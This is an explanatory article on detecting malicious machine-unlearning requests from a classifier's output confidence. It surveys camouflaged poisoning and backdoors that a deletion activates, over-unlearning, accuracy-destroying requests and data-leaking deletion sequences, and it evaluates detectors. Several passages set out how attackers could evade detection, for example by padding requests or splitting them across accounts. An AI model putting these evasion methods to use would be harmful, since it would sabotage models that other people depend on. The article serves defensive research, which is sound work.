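# Detecting malicious machine unlearning requests from black-box output confidence

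## What is a malicious unlearning request, and what can a black-box defender see?

Machine unlearning means changing a trained machine-learning model so that it behaves as if chosen data had never been in its training set. The field grew up alongside privacy laws such as the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation and the California Consumer Privacy Act, which let people ask an organisation to erase their personal data. Deleting a record from a database does not undo what a model has learned from it. An unlearning request is a person's demand that a provider remove specific data from a model. Anyone entitled to send such a request can also send a harmful one. Researchers have built requests that damage the model or activate a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that makes the model give an attacker's chosen answer when an input contains a certain trigger. *Protecting the Undeleted in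 Machine Unlearning* (2026) demonstrates that other requests let an attacker who controls some records learn about other people's records.

Suppose a company trains a classifier on skin photographs from its users and sells access to it. Customers submit photographs, and the classifier labels each one as eczema, psoriasis or ringworm. One contributor leaves the service and asks the company to remove her forty photographs. Those forty are the forget set, and the rest of the training data is the retain set. The company now has to decide how to change the model and, if it is careful, check whether the request is genuine.

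### Exact and approximate unlearning

The company cannot simply remove the effect of forty photographs from a trained neural network. Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2019) give three reasons in *Machine Unlearning*: nobody can efficiently measure how one sample changed the model's parameters, training draws its batches at random, and each update builds on all the updates before it. The safe course is to discard the model and train a new one on the retain set.

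Full retraining is the standard case of exact unlearning, which Cianfarani and Cohen (2026) formally define in *Modeling Deletion Requests in Machine Unlearning*. Let A be the training procedure, D the training data, z the sample to remove and R the unlearning procedure. Unlearning is exact if the models A(D without z) and R(D, A(D), z) have the same probability distribution. The definition compares distributions because two training runs on identical data end in different parameters. Some of the difference a defender sees between the old model and the new one may therefore come only from randomness in training.

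Retraining is often infeasible. Alkhatib, Xiao and Tay (2026), in *Risk-Aware Output Control Should be the Focus of Machine Unlearning*, point out that it is expensive for large models and that owners frequently no longer hold all of the original training data once a model is in service.

Bourtoule and colleagues proposed a faster method of exact unlearning called SISA, for sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated training. The provider splits the training data into shards and trains a sub-model on each one separately. Within a shard, it adds the data slice by slice and saves the parameters before each new slice. When a request arrives, the provider retrains only the sub-models whose shards contain the samples to be removed, starting from the last parameters saved before those samples were added. For a single request, using S shards with R slices each can reduce retraining by a factor of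 up to (R+1)S/2. With 20 shards of 50 slices each, SISA was 4.63 times as fast as full retraining for 8 requests on shopping records and 2.45 times as fast for 18 requests on house-number photographs, and accuracy fell by less than two percentage points. On ImageNet, a much harder dataset, the same setup was only 1.36 times as fast for 39 requests and top-5 accuracy fell by 19.45 points, though starting from a pretrained model reduced the loss to about two points.

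SISA also changes what a defender can see. The sub-models either vote on the label or average their probabilities. If 20 sub-models average, retraining one of them can move any class probability by at most 0.05, so the deletion of a single photograph leaves a faint mark at best. Forty photographs scattered at random would land in about 17 of the 20 shards, and most of the sub-models would change. (The literature does not agree on where SISA belongs. Zhang, Tan and colleagues (2023), in *Exploiting Machine Unlearning for Backdoor Attacks in Deep Learning System*, file it under approximate unlearning, while Shafi K. P., Nocera and colleagues (2025), in *How Secure Is Forgetting?*, count sharded training as exact, which fits the definition above better.)

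Approximate unlearning adjusts the existing model and aims for something close to what retraining would have produced. Its simplest form is gradient ascent. Ordinary training changes the parameters so as to lower the loss, a number that is large when the model gives little probability to the correct label. Gradient ascent raises the loss on the sample to be forgotten:

θ_new = θ + β ∇ℓ(θ; x, y)

Here θ denotes the parameters, β the step size, and ∇ℓ the direction in which the loss on sample x with label y rises fastest. *Provable Unlearning with Gradient Ascent on Two-Layer ReLU Neural Networks* (Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi, 2025) proves that one step of the right size can bring a linear model or a small two-layer network close to a solution that training on the retain set could have reached. The proof requires training samples that are nearly orthogonal, meaning they have almost nothing in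 common, but photographs of one skin condition have a lot in common.

In practice providers would take many gradient ascent steps, which can also damage the model's other predictions. *Efficient Unlearning through Maximizing Relearning Convergence Delay* (2026) warns that gradient ascent can make training unstable. *The Unseen Threat* (2026) describes a steadier variant, NegGrad+, which lowers the loss on the retain set while raising it on the forget set. An honest request may therefore still disturb the predictions that other customers receive if the provider uses a crude method. The change a defender measures depends on the provider's algorithm as well as on the requester's data.

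Cianfarani and Cohen judge that unlearning methods are not yet suitable for large-scale deployment. The evidence on attacks so far comes from experiments.

### What the classifier returns

For each photograph the skin classifier returns three output probabilities that add up to one. Take a photograph from the forget set, with these invented values:

| | Eczema | Psoriasis | Ringworm |
|---|---|---|---|
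| Before deletion | 0.85 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| After deletion | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 |

The output shift is the difference between the two rows. A common measure of its size is half the sum of the absolute changes, here (0.25 + 0.20 + 0.05)/2 = 0.25. The predicted label is eczema in both rows, so a customer who received only labels would see no change.

Confidence is the probability of one class, so a defender has to specify which class to track. In the table, confidence in the top class falls by 0.25 after the deletion. If the contributor had labelled this photograph psoriasis, confidence in the labelled class would have risen by 0.20 after the same deletion. A detector that looks for falling confidence could therefore flag the request or miss it, depending on which class the defender chose.

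### Benign or malicious: a choice between two hypotheses

The defender's task is a hypothesis test. Under the null hypothesis, H0, the request is benign, meaning the requester only wants the named data removed. Under the alternative, H1, the request is malicious, meaning the requester chose or prepared it so that carrying it out harms the model or other people. The defender has the forget set F and the model's output probabilities before and after unlearning, p_before(x) and p_after(x), for each input x in a probe set. The probe set may include the forget set, other images or both. The defender computes a score T(F, p_before, p_after) and flags the request if T exceeds a threshold τ.

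A defender who wants to stop the harm before it happens cannot use p_after, the model's output probabilities after the deletion. Zhang and colleagues instead judge the samples named in the request from the current model's output probabilities, before any retraining. Waiting for p_after gives the defender more information, but it requires carrying out the deletion first, at least on a copy of the model.

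The harder problem is that H0 covers more than one kind of request. Experiments on unlearning often delete samples drawn uniformly at random, but Cianfarani and Cohen argue that real people will not behave that way. People may decide after watching what earlier updates did to the model, which they call adaptivity. People may also coordinate, which they call collectivity. Their example is a guild of romance authors whose members vote to withdraw all their books from a language model's training data. The guild's request is honest, large and concentrated on one kind of text. Cianfarani and Cohen also note that removing a whole class will probably hurt test accuracy far more than removing the same sort of data at random. In their image experiments, requesters who chose samples by their estimated value to the model clearly did more damage than those who chose at random.

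A detector calibrated on random deletions would therefore tend to flag the guild. Some groups might even want the damage. In a data strike, people withhold their data from a company to pressure it, and a mass deletion request is one way to do this. Whoever writes the policy has to decide whether that counts as malicious. A defender can't determine this from the output probabilities, because the same deletions from the same model produce the same range of outputs whatever the requester intended. At most, the outputs can show that a request has the marks or effects of a known attack.

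### Measuring a detector's errors

The detection rate is the share of malicious requests that a detector flags. The false alarm rate is the share of benign requests that it flags. Lowering the threshold τ can raise either rate but never reduce it.

Suppose a detector gives three malicious requests the scores 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and three benign ones 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. With the threshold at 0.55, it catches two of the three attacks and raises no false alarms. At 0.35, it catches all three but wrongly flags one benign request.

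AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, summarizes performance over all thresholds. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen malicious case scores higher than a randomly chosen benign one, with a tie counting as half. In the example, the malicious case scores higher in eight of the nine malicious–benign pairs, so the AUROC is 8/9, or about 0.89. A value of 0.5 is equivalent to guessing, and 1 means perfect separation.

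A published AUROC covers all thresholds, so it can be high even when the detection rate is poor at the low false alarm rates a provider could accept. It may also be calculated over individual samples rather than whole requests. Zhang and colleagues score samples individually, drawing equal numbers of clean and malicious ones. The skin company has to give one verdict on forty photographs together, so it also needs a rule for combining their scores.

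### Who has only black-box access?

A black-box defender can query the model and read its output probabilities, but cannot see its weights or gradients or retrain it. The company that owns the skin classifier is not normally so limited, since it can check whether the forty photographs are really in its training set, inspect the model's internals, and perhaps retrain. In *Threats, Attacks, and Defenses in Machine Unlearning*, Liu, Ye and colleagues (2024) distinguish the developer who trains a model from the service provider who answers queries, and note that different entities can fill the two roles. A clinic chain that resells the classifier under its own name might have only query access, as might an outside auditor or a security team that the model's owners keep separate.

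Such a defender needs more than ordinary query access. Someone must share the forget set with the defender, even though it contains the data a person wants deleted. To obtain p_before, the defender must have queried the old model on the probe set before the deletion or have access to a saved copy. The interface must also return full probabilities. Liu and colleagues list showing only the highest scores as a defence against privacy attacks on unlearning, so a provider that follows this advice protects its contributors but withholds some of the data an outside auditor would measure.

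Owners sometimes choose to look only at outputs. Zhang and colleagues say the attacked party can run their defence itself, and recommend it because it takes little computation, whereas scanning the whole model for backdoors after every request would take a lot. An owner can therefore use an output check as a first filter and follow it with better tools, but the reseller can do this only if the owner provides the second stage.

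### Why verification is a different problem

Much of the research on outputs before and after deletion concerns verification of unlearning, in which a user tests whether the provider deleted the data as promised. *Towards Probabilistic Verification of Machine Unlearning* (Sommer, Song and colleagues, 2020) frames this as a hypothesis test, where H0 is that the server deleted the data and H1 is that it did not. A false positive means wrongly accusing an honest provider, and the test's power is the probability of catching a dishonest one.

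Users can verify unlearning by planting a private marker in their own data and later checking whether the model still reacts to it. In one evaluation, with 5% of users taking part and each marking half of their data, 30 test queries were enough to bring both error rates below one in a thousand. These users know which reaction to test for because they planted the marker. Detecting a malicious request is harder because the defender has to choose a probe set without knowing the attacker's trigger or target.

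Detecting malicious requests also differs from verifying unlearning in how far the provider can be trusted. Zhou, Zhu and Liu (2026), in *Rethinking the Verification of Machine Unlearning*, stress that output-only verification relies on answers from the provider being audited, so outputs that look like deletion do not prove that the data was deleted. When the requester is the suspect, the provider is usually the victim and has less reason to falsify its answers, but an outside auditor still has to trust them.

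A successful verification does not show that the request was benign. If an attacker's remaining data can do harm once the forget set is gone, deleting the forget set perfectly will both pass the user's test and complete the attack.

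## Which attacks use unlearning requests, and what would each change in the outputs?

When the skin company receives a request listing forty photographs, it helps to check first whether those exact photographs were in the training data, and then look at output probabilities. Liu and colleagues divide malicious requests by whether the attacker prepared anything before training. In a direct attack, the attacker prepared nothing and submits photographs the model never saw or altered versions of ones it did. In a preconditioned attack, the attacker contributed specially made photographs before training and now asks the company to delete some of them.

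An owner can catch a direct attack by computing a hash, a short fingerprint of a file, for each requested photograph and checking whether it matches the hash of any training file. Changing even one pixel changes the hash, so an altered copy of a training photograph won't match. A black-box defender has no training files, so the owner would have to share the hashes. Otherwise the defender can only use membership inference, which means judging from the model's behaviour whether a sample was in its training set. Neither check helps against a preconditioned attack, because the requested samples were in the training set.

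The two kinds of attack also work against different unlearning methods. If z was never in the training data D, then D without z is simply D, and retraining gives a model from the same distribution as the old one. A direct attack therefore needs an approximate method that updates the model using whatever the requester sends. Some preconditioned attacks work even against exact unlearning, because the harmful samples stay behind in the retain set. (A person who contributed ordinary photographs and withdraws the ones whose loss hurts most needs no preparation and still passes the membership check. A later section deals with such requests.)

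### Poison and backdoors released by a deletion

*Hidden Poison* (Di, Douglas and colleagues, 2022) introduced camouflaged poisoning. Before training, the attacker contributes a poison set, which pushes the model towards a wrong answer on one chosen image, and a camouflage set, which cancels that effect. The model behaves normally until the attacker requests deletion of the camouflage set. Retraining without that set, even when done correctly, then produces a model that misclassifies the chosen image. In one scenario, a social media platform uses a classifier to filter out unsafe pictures, and the attacker times the deletion request so that a compromising picture of a politician gets through just before an election. The planted images differ from ordinary ones by at most 16 of 255 brightness levels per pixel and have plausible labels, so a human reviewer would probably accept them.

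On the chosen image, confidence should move from the correct class to the attacker's class. The attacker wants accuracy on other images to stay about the same, so a defender would need to have the chosen image in the probe set. Probing the forget set should not help much, because it contains slightly altered images with plausible labels, which the model should treat after the deletion like any other images it has not trained on. A simpler version of the attack, for two-class problems, would be easier to detect because its camouflage set repeats the poisoned images with the opposite label. Deleting that set leaves the same images in the training data under the other label, so confidence in the label given in the deletion request should drop sharply.

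*UBA-Inf* (Huang, Mao and Zhong, 2024) hides a backdoor with camouflage images. The poisoned images carry a trigger and the attacker's label, while the camouflage images carry the same trigger and their correct labels. In one test on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, the trigger sent 21.94% of images to the attacker's class before the camouflage images were deleted and 100% after full retraining without them. Accuracy on clean images rose slightly, from 93.26% to 93.48%, so checking only clean images would not have revealed the backdoor.

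Two approximate unlearning methods also activated the backdoor, raising the trigger's success rate above 80% while lowering clean accuracy by less than four percentage points. Sharded training gave some protection against one of the subtler triggers. On MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, that trigger succeeded 99.68% of the time after full retraining, 65.35% with three shards and 34.66% with five. A cruder trigger still succeeded 100% of the time with five shards.

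Later attacks need less knowledge of the model. Di and colleagues assumed access to its architecture and gradients, and Huang and colleagues needed similar data and a substitute model. *ReVeil* (Alam, Lamri and Maniatakos, 2025) needs none of these. Across four kinds of trigger on CIFAR-10, the attack's average success rate was 17.89% with the camouflage in place and 99.31% after a basic form of SISA removed it.

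To achieve this, the attacker had to make a much larger request. ReVeil used five camouflage images for every poisoned one. With the simplest trigger, the poisoned images amounted to 1% of the clean data, so the forget set for CIFAR-10's 50,000 training photographs would contain about 2,500 camouflage images. Another trigger needed ten times as many, and a request to delete 25,000 images would stand out before anyone queried the model, unless the attacker spread it over many accounts. Huang and colleagues needed to delete only 200 camouflage images in their CIFAR-10 example.

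Alam and colleagues also ran three backdoor detectors on the model before any deletion. One of them, STRIP, uses only output probabilities. It alters an input and checks whether the model's confidence stays unusually high. On CIFAR-10 with the simplest trigger, STRIP detected the backdoor with one camouflage image per poisoned image but missed it with three.

After the deletion, the model's outputs should barely change on clean images but move strongly towards the attacker's class on triggered ones. The defender doesn't know the trigger, but the forget set contains it. Once the camouflage images are gone, the only triggered images left in the training data carry the attacker's label, so the new model should assign the deleted images to that class too. If the skin company's forty photographs carried a trigger for ringworm, confidence in eczema and psoriasis would collapse on them and ringworm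 would gain nearly all of it. After an honest deletion, confidence should fall less on each photograph and shift to whichever condition the photograph resembles.

That prediction is an inference, because the published success rates are based on the labels the model assigns to triggered images, not on its confidence on the deleted images. Alam and colleagues suggest examining the samples in unlearning requests and the model's outputs as a possible defence, but they did not test it.

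A defender who only averages the output shift over a large probe set could miss the backdoor even if some probe images contain the trigger. Each image's output shift is at most 1, so if 10 of 10,000 images contain the trigger, they add at most 0.001 to the average.

### Over-unlearning

*A Duty to Forget, a Right to be Assured?* (Hu, Wang and colleagues, 2023) studies a service that holds a test set but no training data, so it has to use approximate unlearning and cannot check whether a requested sample is genuine. The attacker contributed training data but requests the deletion of altered versions of it. These contain information the attacker never contributed, such as features of a different class, and the service removes that information too. Hu and colleagues call this over-unlearning. In a second version of the attack, the altered samples lie near the model's decision boundary, where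 its two most probable classes are almost tied.

The attacker also wants the altered samples to look normal and to have labels that match the model's current predictions. Checking the labels would therefore not expose these samples, but the model can predict the right label for a photograph near the decision boundary with a confidence of only 0.45.

If the attacker adds features of another class to the deletion request, the unlearning should damage the model's outputs for that class. For example, a person might ask the skin company to delete eczema photographs containing features of ringworm, and confidence would then fall on other customers' ringworm photographs. A probe set containing only eczema photographs could miss this.

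The boundary version should affect outputs more broadly. According to Liu and colleagues, more of the remaining data lies close to the decision boundary after such a request than after a normal one. The gap between the two most probable classes should therefore narrow on many ordinary photographs. For example, if a photograph's probabilities for eczema, psoriasis and ringworm go from 0.85, 0.10 and 0.05 to 0.50, 0.45 and 0.05, the output shift is 0.35 and eczema's lead over psoriasis shrinks from 0.75 to 0.05.

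To tell this apart from the side effects of crude gradient ascent, the defender would need to know how much confidence falls when the same algorithm removes a genuine forget set of the same size and class.

### General loss of accuracy

Some attackers want the model to fail on almost everything. In *Unlearn and Burn*, which the next section covers, the attacker asks the model's owner to unlearn samples that were never in the training data. Liu and colleagues list a preconditioned version, in which the attacker plants data whose deletion makes the whole model less usable.

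The most recent example, *Attack by Unlearning* (Zhang, Wang and Wang, March 2026), targets graph neural networks, which classify the nodes of a network, such as user accounts, from each node's features and connections. A deletion request has to name nodes that exist, so the attacker first plants nodes equal to 5% of the network, each with up to five connections, and later requests their deletion.

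On Pubmed, a network of medical papers in three classes, average accuracy fell from 83.5% to 24.4% after approximate unlearning, which is worse than random guessing. Results varied widely across the five runs, with a standard deviation of 13.7 points. With the same method, accuracy fell from 81.6% to 61.0% on Cora, another network of papers, and from 43.2% to 28.6% on the larger Flickr network.

A defender could hardly miss the average drop of 59 points in accuracy on Pubmed, because it requires at least 59% of the test nodes to change their predicted label. If the defender picked ten test nodes at random, the chance that none had changed would be at most about 0.41¹⁰, or one in 7,000.

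The cause of a collapse in accuracy is harder to identify, because it can be a fragile unlearning method as much as a skilled attacker. In Zhang, Wang and Wang's tests, the attack looked distinctive beside ordinary deletions, which lowered Pubmed accuracy only from 83.1% to 81.8% in a network without planted nodes. But under a second unlearning method, deleting planted nodes that had random features and were not optimised to do harm lowered accuracy from 79.5% to 38.5%.

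Exact unlearning should prevent this attack, even though the attacker prepared it before training. Removing the planted nodes restores the original network, and a model retrained on it should work normally. In camouflaged poisoning, however, the poison stays in the retain set, so retraining activates it.

Graphs also make honest requests harder to judge. Deleting an account removes its connections, which can change the model's outputs for neighbouring accounts even if no parameter changes. When a well-connected user leaves for ordinary reasons, the outputs for neighbouring accounts should therefore shift visibly.

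### Requests that raise the cost of unlearning

*Hard to Forget* (Marchant et al., 2022) proposes an attack that wastes the provider's computing time and leaves the model's answers unchanged. It targets certified removal, in which a provider makes approximate updates that take little computation until a set condition requires it to retrain in full. The attacker plants training data that triggers full retraining after fewer deletions.

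Suppose an update without full retraining takes one unit of computation and full retraining takes 1,000. If the provider has to retrain once in 100 requests, those requests take 1,099 units. If it has to retrain at every fifth request, the same 100 requests take 20,080 units, about 18 times as much.

The attack can succeed without causing abnormal outputs. Full retraining produces the model the provider would want after an honest deletion, with the usual random variation between training runs. A defender might notice that outputs across the whole probe set vary slightly more often, because the provider is retraining more often. But a series of large honest requests could have the same effect, and the provider's computing records would show the extra retraining more clearly.

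### Deletions that expose other people's data

An attacker can also use deletions to extract information from a system that is working correctly. *Protecting the Undeleted in Machine Unlearning* uses simple statistics to distinguish the risk to the person whose data is deleted from the risk to those whose data remains.

Suppose a service publishes the exact sum of five people's ages. The ages are 31, 38, 44, 52 and 60, so the sum is 225. Alice, who is 52, has her record deleted, and the sum becomes 173. Anyone who saw both sums can work out Alice's age, but they learn nothing new about the others. The paper counts exact sums as safe for the people who remain, because anyone can calculate the new sum from the old one and the deleted value.

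Now suppose the service publishes the median, taking the lower of the two middle values when the number of people is even. The median is 44 at first. After Alice leaves, the remaining ages are 31, 38, 44 and 60, so the median becomes 38 and Alice learns the age of someone who never asked for a deletion.

The paper acknowledges that an exact median already exposes one person's value before any deletion. It gives a second example in which a service sorts numbers into two clusters and publishes their averages. The attacker deletes their own numbers one at a time. Several times in simulations, a deletion made exactly one of the other people's numbers switch clusters, which let the attacker calculate that number from the change in the averages.

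The strongest result concerns a task that the service can perform once under differential privacy, which limits how much any single record can affect the output. The dataset contains marker records, and their number determines which batch of questions about the other records the service must answer approximately. Answering one batch is safe, but an attacker who controls the markers can delete them in stages, collect the answers to every batch, and reconstruct almost all the other records. The number of markers must grow with the dataset, but it can grow arbitrarily slowly. The theorem holds for any algorithm that solves the task afresh after each deletion. However, the task is artificial, and the proof does not show that an image classifier would leak in the same way.

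This attack produces no abnormal outputs for the defender to detect, because the attacker only compares outputs from before and after a deletion, and an honest deletion of the same records would produce the same outputs. The sequence of requests might look unusual, for example if linked accounts deleted one record at a time and queried the model between deletions. The defender's access is also a risk, because anyone who holds both sets of outputs can make the same comparison.

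### Expected traces

The last two columns of the table are inferences from how each attack works. The experiments above measured predicted labels and accuracy, which do not show how much confidence changed.

| Family | Forget set | Harm | Expected trace (inferred) | Inputs on which it would show (inferred) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camouflaged poisoning | Planted images with plausible labels | Wrong answer on one chosen image | Confidence moves from the correct class to the attacker's class | The chosen image; also the forget set if it repeats poisoned images with opposite labels |
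| Camouflaged backdoor | Planted images with the trigger and correct labels | Attacker controls the answer on triggered images | Confidence in the labelled classes collapses and one class gains it | Triggered images, including the forget set |
| Over-unlearning | Altered versions of contributed samples | Model loses more than the requester contributed | Top-class confidence falls and the two leading classes move closer together | Ordinary images, especially from a class whose features the attacker added |
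| General loss of accuracy | Samples never used in training, or planted ones | Wrong answers on most inputs | Large shifts, with many changed labels | Almost any ordinary input |
| Higher unlearning cost | Planted samples that bring full retraining forward | Wasted computing time | Nothing beyond normal variation from retraining | None in particular |
| Learning about other people's data | The attacker's own records, often deleted in stages | Exposure of people who did not request deletion | The same as for an honest deletion of those records | None that separates the attack from an honest request |

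## Can the model's confidence in the requested samples expose an attack before deletion?

Before the skin company deletes anything, a defender can query the current model on the forty photographs in the request and read the probabilities. What the defender can learn from them depends on whether the photographs are camouflage planted in the training data or foreign or altered samples that the model never saw. The main published test of output probabilities covers planted camouflage. For foreign or altered samples, the main test evaluates checks that compare images without querying the model.

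### Why camouflage samples can look uncertain

Zhang and colleagues built a camouflaged backdoor attack called BAU and designed two detectors for it that use only output probabilities. The attack has two versions. In the single-image version, the attacker wants a wrong answer on one chosen picture and on slightly noisy copies of it. The attacker plants some copies with the attacker's label (the poison) and others with the correct label (the camouflage). In the trigger version, which has the same set-up as *UBA-Inf*, a small white square in the corner of any picture is meant to produce the attacker's answer.

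On MNIST, the single-image version used 5 poisoned copies and 15 camouflage copies. To the model these are practically one image with two conflicting labels. Training usually minimises cross-entropy loss, which for each sample is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the label. Suppose the model had to return the same output for all 20 copies, with probability q for the correct class and 1 − q for the attacker's class. The total loss would be

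L(q) = −15 ln q − 5 ln(1 − q)

and it is smallest at q = 15/20 = 0.75. The model would then predict the correct label, so the backdoor would stay silent, but with a confidence of only 0.75. An ordinary training image has no rival with a different label, and training can push its confidence close to 1. A real network can beat 0.75 by memorising the noise in individual copies, so the calculation shows the direction of the effect and not its exact size.

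The trigger version of the attack should have a weaker effect on the model's confidence. A handwritten 3 with a white square still looks different from a 7 with a white square, so the model has some way to fit both labels.

### Gini impurity and sub-model disagreement

The first detector measures how widely the model spreads its probability, using a quantity called Gini impurity:

G(x) = 1 − Σ p_c(x)²

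Here p_c(x) is the probability of class c for the input x, and the sum runs over all classes. Gini impurity equals the chance that two labels drawn independently from the output probabilities would differ. If the skin classifier returns 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01, the impurity is about 0.04. If it returns 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the impurity is 0.54. With three classes, the maximum is 2/3, which occurs when all are equally likely. The defender flags a sample if its impurity exceeds a threshold.

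This score ignores the label in the request. Suppose a contributor labelled a photograph eczema and the model gives eczema 0.01, psoriasis 0.98 and ringworm 0.01. The impurity is still 0.04, although the model clearly never learned the label. A defender who has the labels could also check the model's confidence in the labelled class, which would expose this sample.

The second detector works only with SISA, because it needs several sub-models. It calculates the standard deviation of the sub-models' confidence in the sample's correct class. Zhang and colleagues call this score similarity, although it rises as the sub-models disagree. The idea is that only the sub-model trained on a camouflage sample will have high confidence in that sample's correct class. The others have seen the trigger in poisoned pictures, and what they have learned about it does not carry over well to this sample.

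In an invented example, five sub-models give the correct class of an ordinary photograph confidences of 0.95, 0.92, 0.90, 0.93 and 0.90, with a standard deviation of about 0.02. For a camouflage photograph, they give 0.95, 0.30, 0.20, 0.30 and 0.25, with a standard deviation of about 0.28. The sub-model that trained on the camouflage photograph is as confident about it as it would be about an ordinary one, so the impurity of that sub-model's output would not expose the attack on its own.

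The disagreement score uses only the sub-models' outputs, but a customer of a sharded service normally sees only their vote or average. The impurity tests on sharded models also required inside knowledge, because Zhang and colleagues scored each sample on the sub-model whose shard contained it. A reseller could instead compute the impurity of the averaged probabilities, though Zhang and colleagues did not test this. In the example, average confidence in the correct class is 0.92 for the ordinary photograph and 0.40 for the camouflage, so averaging need not hide the difference.

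### How well the two scores separated camouflage from clean samples

Zhang and colleagues used four image datasets: MNIST, Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing), GTSRB (German traffic signs in 43 classes) and CIFAR-10. For each test they drew equal numbers of clean training samples and camouflage samples and calculated the AUROC. They tested impurity on a single model, on five shards, and on a single shard with five slices. They tested disagreement on three, five, seven and nine shards, and only against the trigger version. They expected disagreement to work poorly against the single-image version, because even the sub-model trained on a camouflage copy classifies that copy with low confidence.

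The table gives the AUROC values for the initial model, before any deletion. The averages are calculated from the published values.

| Dataset | Single image: impurity, one model | Single image: impurity, five shards | Trigger: impurity, one model | Trigger: impurity, five shards | Trigger: disagreement, five shards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.947 | 0.964 | 0.836 | 0.712 | 0.853 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.909 | 0.877 | 0.767 | 0.652 | 0.837 |
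| GTSRB | 1.000 | 0.977 | 0.836 | 0.645 | 0.763 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1.000 | 0.840 | 0.919 | 0.789 | 0.820 |
| Average | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.84 | 0.70 | 0.82 |

Impurity works better against the single-image version than against the trigger version, as the label conflict would suggest. However, the near-perfect scores are based on few samples, because the attack on a single model planted only 10 or 15 camouflage copies.

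Sharding made impurity less effective against the trigger version, lowering its average from 0.84 to 0.70. Slicing made almost no difference. Disagreement made up much of the loss, but its average also fell as the number of shards grew, from 0.85 with three shards to 0.80 with seven and 0.77 with nine. Across all four datasets and four shard settings, disagreement averaged 0.812.

The two scores weaken for different reasons. On CIFAR-10, the attacker planted 100 camouflage images against a single model and 600 against five shards, or about 120 per shard. Each sub-model therefore had roughly as many camouflage images as the single model but only a fifth as many clean ones, which Zhang and colleagues suggest let it fit the camouflage better. The disagreement score weakens because sub-models trained on less data are less consistent on clean samples too.

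An owner might still choose sharding because the attacker then needs more camouflage images, six times as many on CIFAR-10 with five shards and four times as many on MNIST. But sharding also lowers accuracy. On CIFAR-10, accuracy fell from 87.21% with a single model to 81.29% with five shards and 78.36% with nine. On MNIST, it fell by less than one percentage point with nine shards.

Even 0.84 compares well with the results of two established backdoor scanners that Zhang and colleagues ran on the initial models, although both scanners need access to the model's internals. One averaged an AUROC of 0.469 at telling backdoored models from clean ones, slightly worse than guessing. The other's warning index averaged about half the level that indicates a backdoor. The scanners are designed to detect a working backdoor, which the camouflage had switched off, whereas the impurity score is designed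 to detect the camouflage itself.

### Scores from models that had already deleted some camouflage

Zhang and colleagues also calculated AUROC values on later models, after the owner had deleted 20%, 40%, 60% and 80% of the camouflage. Some of their summary figures combine these with results from the initial model. For example, they report that impurity separated the samples perfectly in 12 of 20 single-model tests of the single-image attack, but only 4 of the 20 tests used an initial model, and impurity was perfect in 2 of those 4. They also report that disagreement beat impurity by an average of 0.113 with five shards. This average includes all the models, but the gain on the initial models alone was similar, at 0.12.

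Most scores improved as deletions went on. Against the trigger version on MNIST, impurity on a single model rose from 0.836 initially to 0.962 after 80% of the camouflage was deleted. The loss calculation above suggests this is because, once only 3 of 15 camouflage copies remain beside 5 poisoned ones, the best common output gives the correct class a probability of 3/8, less than it gives the attacker's class. On CIFAR-10, however, the same score reached 0.958 after 60% was deleted and then dropped to 0.806 at 80%.

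These later scores help only if the attacker spreads out the requests, because a single request leaves the defender with only the initial model to judge by. BAU's attacker can submit the camouflage in small batches to avoid suspicion. Averaged over the four datasets, the trigger worked on about 13% of test images after half the deletions and about 85% at the end. A defender who missed the early batches but caught the later ones could therefore still prevent most of the harm. On MNIST, however, the trigger worked on 59% of images once 80% of the camouflage was gone.

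### From single samples to whole requests

An AUROC of 0.84 for one photograph could translate into much better performance on a request for forty. Suppose the scores of clean and camouflage samples both follow a bell curve with the same spread, and their averages lie d standard deviations apart. Then

AUROC = Φ(d/√2)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, and an AUROC of 0.84 corresponds to a d of about 1.4. Averaging the scores of n independent samples multiplies the gap by √n. With four camouflage samples the AUROC rises to about 0.98, and with forty it is practically 1.

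The attacker can make the average score less useful by padding the request with ordinary photographs. If only one of the four photographs is camouflage, the AUROC for the average falls to about 0.69. The attacker could also open several accounts and request one deletion from each, so that the defender has nothing to average. Using the highest score in the request instead would resist padding, but a large honest request is likely to contain at least one photograph on which the model has low confidence, which could cause a false alarm.

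Independence is also doubtful for the samples of honest requesters. A contributor who took all forty photographs with a poor camera might get a high impurity score on every one, and averaging the scores would make the defender more certain of a wrong conclusion. Zhang and colleagues avoided this problem by drawing their clean samples at random from the training data. People with a rare form of psoriasis, or whose photographs carry the wrong diagnosis, would also tend to produce high scores, and someone who has discovered a wrong diagnosis has a particular reason to ask for deletion. The number of such false alarms a provider could tolerate depends on how rare real attacks are, which a later section discusses.

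### What later attacks do to the assumption

Neither detector seems to have been replicated in 2025 or 2026, and a newer kind of attack could defeat them. *Benign on Label, Malicious by Design* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents a backdoor attack in which every planted image keeps its correct label. When the trigger was added to CIFAR-10 images, the model assigned 12.67% of them to the attacker's class before the deletion and 87.87% after the owner used gradient ascent to remove 250 camouflage images.

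The model's output is uncertain on BAU's camouflage images because similar images carry different labels. In this newer attack, the poisoned images really belong to the attacker's target class and the camouflage images to other classes, so the model can fit both from their content. The attacker also favours camouflage images that the model classifies correctly by a clear margin. Impurity should therefore be lower on these images than on BAU's camouflage, and perhaps no higher than on ordinary photographs.

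That is an inference, because Zhao and colleagues tested two other defences: fine-pruning, which removes neurons that clean images rarely activate, and STRIP, the output-based test described earlier. They cite BAU but did not run its detectors. Reviews of the field don't identify a successor either. *Protecting Sensitive Knowledge Under LLM Unlearning* (2026) lists several attacks that exploit unlearning, but the defences it names alongside them are meant to limit information leaks.

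The high AUROC values in the table therefore apply to an attack whose designers weren't trying to evade the detector. An attacker who expects an impurity check can train a similar model, discard the camouflage images it is uncertain about, and plant the rest. Using only images that the model classifies confidently might make the camouflage less effective or require more of it. Testing that trade-off would reveal more about the detector than testing on another dataset.

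### Requests for altered or foreign samples

BAU's detectors rely on a label conflict from training, which need not exist if the requested samples were not in the training data. The harm can also be much cruder than a backdoor, such as a loss of accuracy. In *Unlearn and Burn*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2024) submitted between 10 and 100 slightly altered training images for unlearning and measured how much accuracy the model lost. (This is Yangsibo Huang, not the Huang of *UBA-Inf*, and the paper appeared at ICLR 2025.) They used gradient ascent and two variants meant to also preserve the model's behaviour on the retain set.

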